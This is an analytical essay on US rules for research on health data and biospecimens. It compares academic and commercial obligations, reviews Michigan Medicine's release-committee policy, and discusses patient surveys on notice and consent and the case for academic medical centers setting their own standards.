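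The survey also suggests that academics do not depend mainly on industry. Spector-Bagdady reports that 84% of the geneticists had worked with government databases and 21% with private ones. Government databases were the least likely to restrict publication or require co-authorship. But their users sometimes needed their own equipment and software, so free access could still be expensive. She and her colleagues found no significant difference between government, private and consortium databases in how well they represented people of different ancestries.

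Hospitals have also helped build industry's datasets, as the University of Chicago did when it gave Google the records at issue in the Dinerstein case. In July 2023, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of that lawsuit on different grounds from the trial judge, holding that Dinerstein lacked standing to sue in federal court because he had not alleged a concrete injury. Google had promised not to identify patients, and he did not claim that it had identified him. The court therefore did not decide whether the university's license to use the resulting models was an unlawful payment. A patient in his position will find it hard to challenge a similar deal, which leaves hospitals largely free to supply companies with de-identified records.

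### Heavier rules for companies or lighter rules for universities

Louis Enriquez-Sarano (2020) reached a similar conclusion from the market in medical records in *Data-Rich and Knowledge-Poor*, a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*. Enriquez-Sarano attributes that market to two laws. HITECH, a 2009 statute, encouraged hospitals to replace paper charts with electronic ones. HIPAA gave insurers and record software vendors access to those charts and let them sell the contents after removing identifiers. Academic scientists had no comparable way to gather records in bulk. UnitedHealth's data subsidiary, Optum, held records on 216 million patients, and in 2016 IBM bought three firms that together held 310 million patient records.

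Enriquez-Sarano argues that these laws created two tracks for research on medical records, one with ethical review and one without. He proposes that Congress let companies keep making money from de-identified records if they report on their data collection, submit their research to independent ethical review and make data available to academics. He explains industry's advantage more specifically than Spector-Bagdady does, because he identifies who receives the records and why. But the two tracks do not separate universities from companies as neatly as he suggests, since academics who study de-identified records do not need IRB review under the Common Rule either.

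The National Academies would reduce the difference by easing the rules for universities, and their 2025 report proposes no new duties for companies. It cites survey estimates that the typical academic researcher spends more than 40% of research time on administrative and regulatory matters, which include much more than the protection of human subjects. One of its three principles is that the strictness of a rule should match the risk of the activity, which resembles Spector-Bagdady's complaint that current law ignores the risks of secondary research. Its 53 options include joint guidance on what "identifiable" means under HIPAA and the Common Rule, and making the FDA the only regulator of human subjects protection in clinical investigations. The report also criticizes universities for interpreting federal rules in the strictest way when a more lenient reading would comply.

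Both approaches assume that similar research should have similar rules. Barbara Evans, a law professor, doubts this is workable. In *The Perils of Parity* (2020), she considers whether citizen science, in which people outside research institutions run studies, should follow the same ethical and privacy principles as traditional research. The Common Rule works through institutions that sign assurances, maintain IRBs and can lose federal grants. A group of patients pooling data from their own glucose monitors has none of these, and requiring the group to create them might end the project. The objection is weaker for a company with millions of customers, which can afford a review board. Still, Congress could not just extend the Common Rule to everyone, because it would need a different way to enforce the rule against organizations without federal money.

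### Who is wronged

The subtitle of Spector-Bagdady's 2021 article refers to an "inequitable distribution of regulatory burden," which suggests that academic researchers are the ones treated unfairly. Their complaint is legitimate but limited. They accept many of these duties in return for public money, and taxpayers can reasonably expect consent and shared data from research they fund. A researcher is not wronged just because a privately funded competitor has fewer obligations. The complaint is stronger where a duty is very burdensome and protects nobody, such as having to satisfy two definitions of identifiability for the same file.

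Patients and customers have a different grievance, since the law may give them little say over uses of their data that they would refuse. Lightening the rules for universities would not help them. Some of them may also bear more of the burden than others. *Health Information Equity* (2017), an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, argues that research ethics attends to groups that studies leave out but neglects groups whose information researchers overuse. It recommends that data collection for public research expand beyond the people who are worst off.

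The public also loses when a company controls access to data that other scientists need. A geneticist in the interview study had a paper rejected because the company that owned the data would not let the authors deposit it, as the journal required. Another said the same company limited each paper to results for 10,000 genetic variants.

*The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms* (Alberto, Alberto and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen when outsiders cannot check the data behind a medical tool. The medical records company Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters across three hospital systems to develop a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model without thorough independent validation, and researchers who later tested it on other patients found that it predicted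 sepsis poorly.

Academic data are not always easy to check either. Geneticists complained that colleagues uploaded only a fraction of what a second team would need, and one suspected that some scientists wrote narrow consent forms to avoid sharing. Still, federally funded researchers have an enforceable duty to share. Removing that duty would bring their burden closer to a company's, but outsiders could then verify even less research.

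## The proposal that academic medical centers set their own standards

In her 2021 article, Spector-Bagdady argued that academic medical centers should set their own standards, which would require no new legislation. These would cover commercializing the data and specimens the centers generate, letting their researchers use industry data, and a baseline of informed consent from their patients. The aim is to keep the data accessible for future research.

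A standard for commercialization has to cover more than cash sales. Spector-Bagdady (2023), in *Consent Does Not Scale*, lists other ways companies pay hospitals for data, such as licenses to the models they train, discounted analysis and invoice credits. Her examples include $440,000 that Epic awarded to her own institution, Michigan Medicine, in 2018.

A standard for industry data would govern the terms that AMC researchers accept from companies. In *The Genetic Data Market*, Spector-Bagdady reports that some companies restrict data sharing even when researchers are using NIH money, and that these agreements can conflict with NIH's sharing rules. She calls the result a "tragedy of the anti-commons," a phrase she borrows from Rebecca Eisenberg and Michael Heller. It describes a valuable resource that goes underused because too many owners can exclude others from it. An AMC could, for instance,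 refuse to sign any contract that stops its researchers from depositing data.

The baseline for patients addresses a difference in legal protection within the hospital. Spector-Bagdady (2020) points out in *Hospitals should act now to notify patients about research use* that the law gives research participants more disclosure and consent protections than it gives patients receiving ordinary care.

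### Why institutions rather than Congress

Federal rules leave hospitals wide discretion over de-identified material, and a hospital can promise its patients more than the law requires. Hospitals also have bargaining power that a single patient lacks. Companies such as Nebula Genomics have tried to give people ownership of their own data, but *Public More Protective Of Their Health Information Than Their Biospecimens* (Borfitz, 2022) reports Spector-Bagdady's objection that "almost no one is Henrietta Lacks." One person's specimen is worth very little when a study needs hundreds of thousands.

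By 2025, Spector-Bagdady saw few alternatives. She expected little from new privacy legislation and called self-governance in the commercial sharing of health data "roundly ineffective."

She has also called for uniform disclosure rules across consumer, clinical and research settings, as Chief Healthcare Executive reported. AMCs cannot create these on their own, because no hospital is involved when a customer mails saliva to a testing company. Only lawmakers or regulators could make the company follow the same disclosure rules as a hospital.

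### Michigan Medicine's policy

Michigan Medicine launched its own system in 2018, and Spector-Bagdady sits on the committee that runs it. Gavin's *As Hospitals Walk Tightrope of Patient Data Sharing*, an article from the university's news service, describes how the system worked in 2020.

People who volunteer for a study at the university also receive a separate consent form about sharing their samples and information outside the university. Research staff discuss the form with them and assess whether they understand it. One signature covers all approved industry use, but if a company's project needs a person's samples, staff tell that person about the project and the company. More than half of those asked have agreed. They can later revoke their consent, which stops any further sharing.

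If a volunteer refuses, the university marks their samples and health record as off-limits to industry. Its own researchers can still use them for academic work. Federal rules are much weaker, since they generally allow a hospital to remove the identifiers from the tissue of someone who refused and give it to a company.

The Human Data and Biospecimen Release Committee must approve any transfer of data or specimens to a non-academic organization. As Spector-Bagdady explained in her NIH Collaboratory talk, this includes de-identified data and material collected before the Common Rule changed. The committee meets every two weeks and considers about three new proposals each time, or nearly 80 a year. Nearly all have been research partnerships rather than outright sales. The committee also requires the extra consent when an academic organization works through a commercial platform, such as a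 company-supported disease registry.

Summary statistics that reveal nothing about individuals do not need review. Neither does material from a company-sponsored trial if the trial's arrangements already include sharing it with the company. In rare cases the committee can waive its usual consent requirement, for example when a disease affects so few people that the search for a treatment may outweigh each participant's right to decide.

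The committee has rejected only a few proposals outright, mainly because they relied on samples that predated the new consent form and the researchers couldn't easily contact the people who had provided them. The low rejection rate could mean that researchers design their projects to comply, or that the committee is lenient. Its members work for the institution that gains from the partnerships, and one of them, Sachin Kheterpal, is an investigator on grants from companies including Apple and Merck.

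The extra form is for research volunteers, who are a minority of patients. According to *Respecting Autonomy And Enabling Diversity* (Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues, 2021), other patients sign a general consent to treatment and get a privacy notice, which mentions that the hospital may use health information for research, generally under IRB oversight. Patients who object can opt out only by not getting care at that hospital.

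### What people say they want to know

In 2018, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues published a national survey of 886 adults about company access to leftover, de-identified specimens from a university or hospital biobank. Gavin's *Survey Offers Hospital Biobanks a Lesson in Gaining Patient Trust* reports that only one in four would be comfortable with this and two-thirds would want to know about it. In her 2020 talk, Spector-Bagdady reported that 77% were uncomfortable with a university hospital using specimens to generate income and 62% thought any profits should support only future research.

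The researchers concluded that biobanks should disclose more than the revised Common Rule requires, including where the money goes. Jodyn Platt, the senior author, said that people are less likely to take part when they learn of commercial interests, but that a promise to reinvest the money "will re-engage trust." The 62% figure shows that people like the idea of reinvestment, but not how many would change their minds about donating because of it.

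A larger survey in 2022 asked 2,054 adults when they would want a hospital to notify them. The University of Michigan's *Whether it’s medical records, blood or tissue, patients want to know* explains the method. Respondents watched a video about a fictional patient and learned the rules on access to her data and samples. They then rated, on a four-point scale, how much they would want to be notified in eight scenarios. The scenarios differed in the material (health information or specimens), the user (a university or a company) and whether the material was identifiable.

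More people wanted notice when their health information was used than when their specimens were, and more wanted it when the user was a company than when it was a university. About 40% were interested in notice when a university used de-identified material. A majority said it was "very true" that they would want notice of commercial use of their specimens, even if the specimens were de-identified. These results undercut the 2015 federal proposal, which would have protected specimens more strictly than data, partly on the assumption that people cared more about specimens.

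Respondents had just learned about a subject that most patients never think about, and asking for notice took no effort. The survey is therefore better evidence of which uses concern people most than of how many patients would read a notice.

### How asking for consent changes a dataset

Consent can also affect who ends up in a database. The 2021 study by Spector-Bagdady and colleagues examined the Michigan Genomics Initiative, a biobank that asks surgical patients for broad consent. Of about 1.24 million adults who visited Michigan Medicine between 2012 and 2019, 95,206 were eligible to join and 67,687 (71.1% of those eligible) enrolled.

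| Patients | White | Black | Asian | Other or unknown race | Hispanic, of any race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.8% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Eligible | 86.7% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Enrolled | 89.7% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

Among eligible patients, 47.6% of Black patients and 48.1% of Asian patients declined, compared with 26.4% of White patients. To calculate these rates, the researchers assumed that recruiters had approached every eligible patient, but they could not check this.

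Consent explains only part of the change. The share of Asian patients fell by more than half before anyone was asked to consent. The effect of eligibility on the share of Black patients is hard to see in the table because the hospital had recorded race much less completely for its patients in general than for surgical patients. Among patients recorded as White, Black or Asian, the Black share falls from 8.9% of all patients to 7.3% of those eligible and 5.3% of those enrolled, so eligibility and consent contribute similar amounts to the drop.

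An AMC could therefore make its biobank more representative without giving up consent. Michigan's recruiters approached adults having blood drawn before surgery, during typical surgical hours, and used materials only in English. Recruiting in other clinics and translating the materials might bring in some of the missing patients, but might not persuade people who distrust the research.

### Notice without a choice

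In 2023, Spector-Bagdady argued that academic medical centers owe patients notice of commercial use but generally do not need their consent. She was responding to *Selling Clinical Biospecimens* (2023), in which Schwartz and Hartsock asked whether hospitals owe patients more than the law requires.

Spector-Bagdady borrows the phrase "consent does not scale" from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. She considers the cost of requesting, storing and sometimes withdrawing consent for every leftover specimen prohibitive at the scale research needs. Consent can also make the collection less diverse, as it did at Michigan, and it may not inform anyone. In studies, people learn more about commercialization and become less willing to donate when a researcher discusses it with them at length. A form that mentions it, which is what patients would get during ordinary care, changes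 neither their knowledge nor their consent rate.

Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that people who benefit from a learning health system, one that continually improves care by studying its own patients, may have a moral obligation to take part in low-risk research with their data. Spector-Bagdady largely agrees. She told Borfitz that "it really shouldn't be a democracy" when the risk to individuals is extremely low and the benefit to the community is great.

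However, Faden and colleagues were discussing research in general, not sales to companies. A patient who benefits from better care at her hospital has more reason to help improve that care than to help a company that keeps its results secret or whose product may never reach her. Spector-Bagdady similarly says that not all commercial research contributes to the public good. Patients also want notice of commercial use more than of university use, and can lose trust when commercial use surprises them, so she finds it hard to justify telling them nothing. Notifying patients without letting them opt out is also unlikely to reduce the supply of specimens.

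The cost argument is strongest for leftover tissue from every patient in a hospital. Consent has worked on a large scale when patients join a defined program. Schwartz and Hartsock describe a partnership between Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania and the drug company Regeneron. By July 2023, the partnership had sequenced the DNA of more than 184,000 consenting patients. Regeneron received broad permission to use their specimens, and more than 4,500 patients received results that could affect their care.

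The 2023 position also seems weaker than the 2021 call for "baseline informed consent standards." The two are compatible if the baseline means explaining research use in the forms that every patient already signs. That reading fits Spector-Bagdady's earlier work, which had urged hospitals to notify patients a year before the 2021 article appeared. The positions conflict if informed consent includes a right to refuse. Michigan's policy lets research volunteers refuse industry use, but under the 2023 proposal a surgical patient would only be told that the hospital might sell her tissue and could not prevent the sale.

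Many people want more than notice. In a survey by the American Medical Association, almost 80% of patients wanted to be able to opt out of sharing some or all of their health data with companies, and more than 75% wanted companies to ask before using any of it. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reported the choices of participants in an Australian genetic screening project, who could decide separately about each kind of user. Of nearly 4,300 people, 78.2% allowed universities to use their samples and data, but only 33.7% allowed the commercial sector to do so. If American patients chose similarly, an opt-in rule would remove most material from commercial research. That supports Spector-Bagdady's concern about supply, but notice without a choice would then override what most patients would have chosen.

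A notice can still help patients who cannot opt out. They can complain, or choose another hospital if their insurance and health allow it. A hospital that has to publish its arrangements may also avoid those it would struggle to defend. Spector-Bagdady leaves open whether notice would stabilize trust, change how patients behave in the clinic or further marginalize some groups.

Neither notice nor consent restricts what a company does with the data afterward. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) notes the view that consent offers little privacy protection and never justifies broad sharing on its own. It also describes a federally funded collection of hospital records that researchers can analyze only inside a controlled system and cannot download. An AMC could require the same of its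 industry partners, however it handles patients' permission.

### Bargaining with expertise

An AMC can impose such terms only if companies need what it has. Spector-Bagdady used to argue that the more than $12 billion AMCs receive from NIH gave them more bargaining power than they were using. *The Genetic Data Market* revises this argument. By her account, the Trump administration had canceled about $11 billion in research grants to universities, so AMCs were more likely to need companies and had less to offer them.

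AMCs were also losing their special access to patient records. UnitedHealth had acquired stakes in more than 100 outpatient surgical centers in one year, and more than 337,000 digital health apps were collecting data directly from consumers. AMCs were weak in computing too. The University of Michigan reported access to 300 graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models, while OpenAI had 16,000 at one Texas site. Michigan had joined an OpenAI program that offers universities research money and computing.

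Spector-Bagdady thinks academic medical centers should now rely on the expertise of their researchers. Academic partners give companies new methods, patients for trials, and publications in respected journals. 23andMe, for example, relies on what customers report about their own health, and regulators were initially skeptical of such data. One geneticist said that working with academics "legitimizes 23andMe as a company" and may help it sell data to drug developers.

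She wants institutions to use this expertise collectively, because individual researchers have little incentive to hold out for better terms. When her team asked geneticists how they chose a database, none brought up the diversity of its participants, though almost all called it important when pressed. They needed large datasets quickly to publish and win promotion. She therefore argues that AMCs should require industry partners to follow policies that make research useful to historically excluded communities. This goes beyond the 2021 standards, which dealt more with permission and control over data than with who benefits from the results. Spector-Bagdady leaves the exact terms to other work.

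She cites as precedent the restrictions on drug company sales representatives. In the early 2000s, Yale, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Davis, banned them from campus, and many other hospitals followed. Clinicians at these centers then prescribed fewer of the promoted drugs and more of the unpromoted ones, which were often cheaper generics. The bans show that institutions can change their relationships with industry without waiting for Congress, and that doing so can affect patient care.

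But a hospital that refuses a data partnership may lose research funding, computing time and publications, whereas it gave up little by banning sales visits. An institution also has less control over expertise than over access to its buildings. Spector-Bagdady notes that researchers often keep their relationships with a database when they move to another university, and a scientist who has lost her grants may accept a company's terms or go to work for it.

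### Whether companies can go elsewhere

A company that dislikes one AMC's terms can approach another, buy records from a data broker or collect data from consumers. Michigan's policy still protects Michigan's patients, but it does not change how the company treats anyone else. The policy might even send business to hospitals with looser terms. This objection is weaker when an AMC has something rare, such as a team with unusual skills or samples from patients with an unusual disease.

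Stricter standards could also widen the gap that Spector-Bagdady criticizes, since they would give academic researchers more duties but would not apply to companies' own databases. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* found that registry studies in Finland had suffered within three years of a stricter law on secondary use of data. Researchers who had needed only a minimal budget now had to pay application fees and rent secure computing.

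Michigan avoids much of this burden because its committee does not review purely academic research. The rest falls on researchers with industry partners, who may lose a project because nobody can contact the people who gave samples years ago. A standard for industry data would affect more academics, because a geneticist whose university rejects a company's publication terms may have no other database large enough for the study.

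Both problems would shrink if many AMCs adopted similar terms, and a professional body could help them do so without legislation. In 2024, the American Medical Association's ethics council proposed a new opinion for the profession's ethics code on hospitals' role as "repositories and stewards" of patient data, including de-identified data. The code has no direct authority over data companies, but it could give hospitals a common position in negotiations with them.
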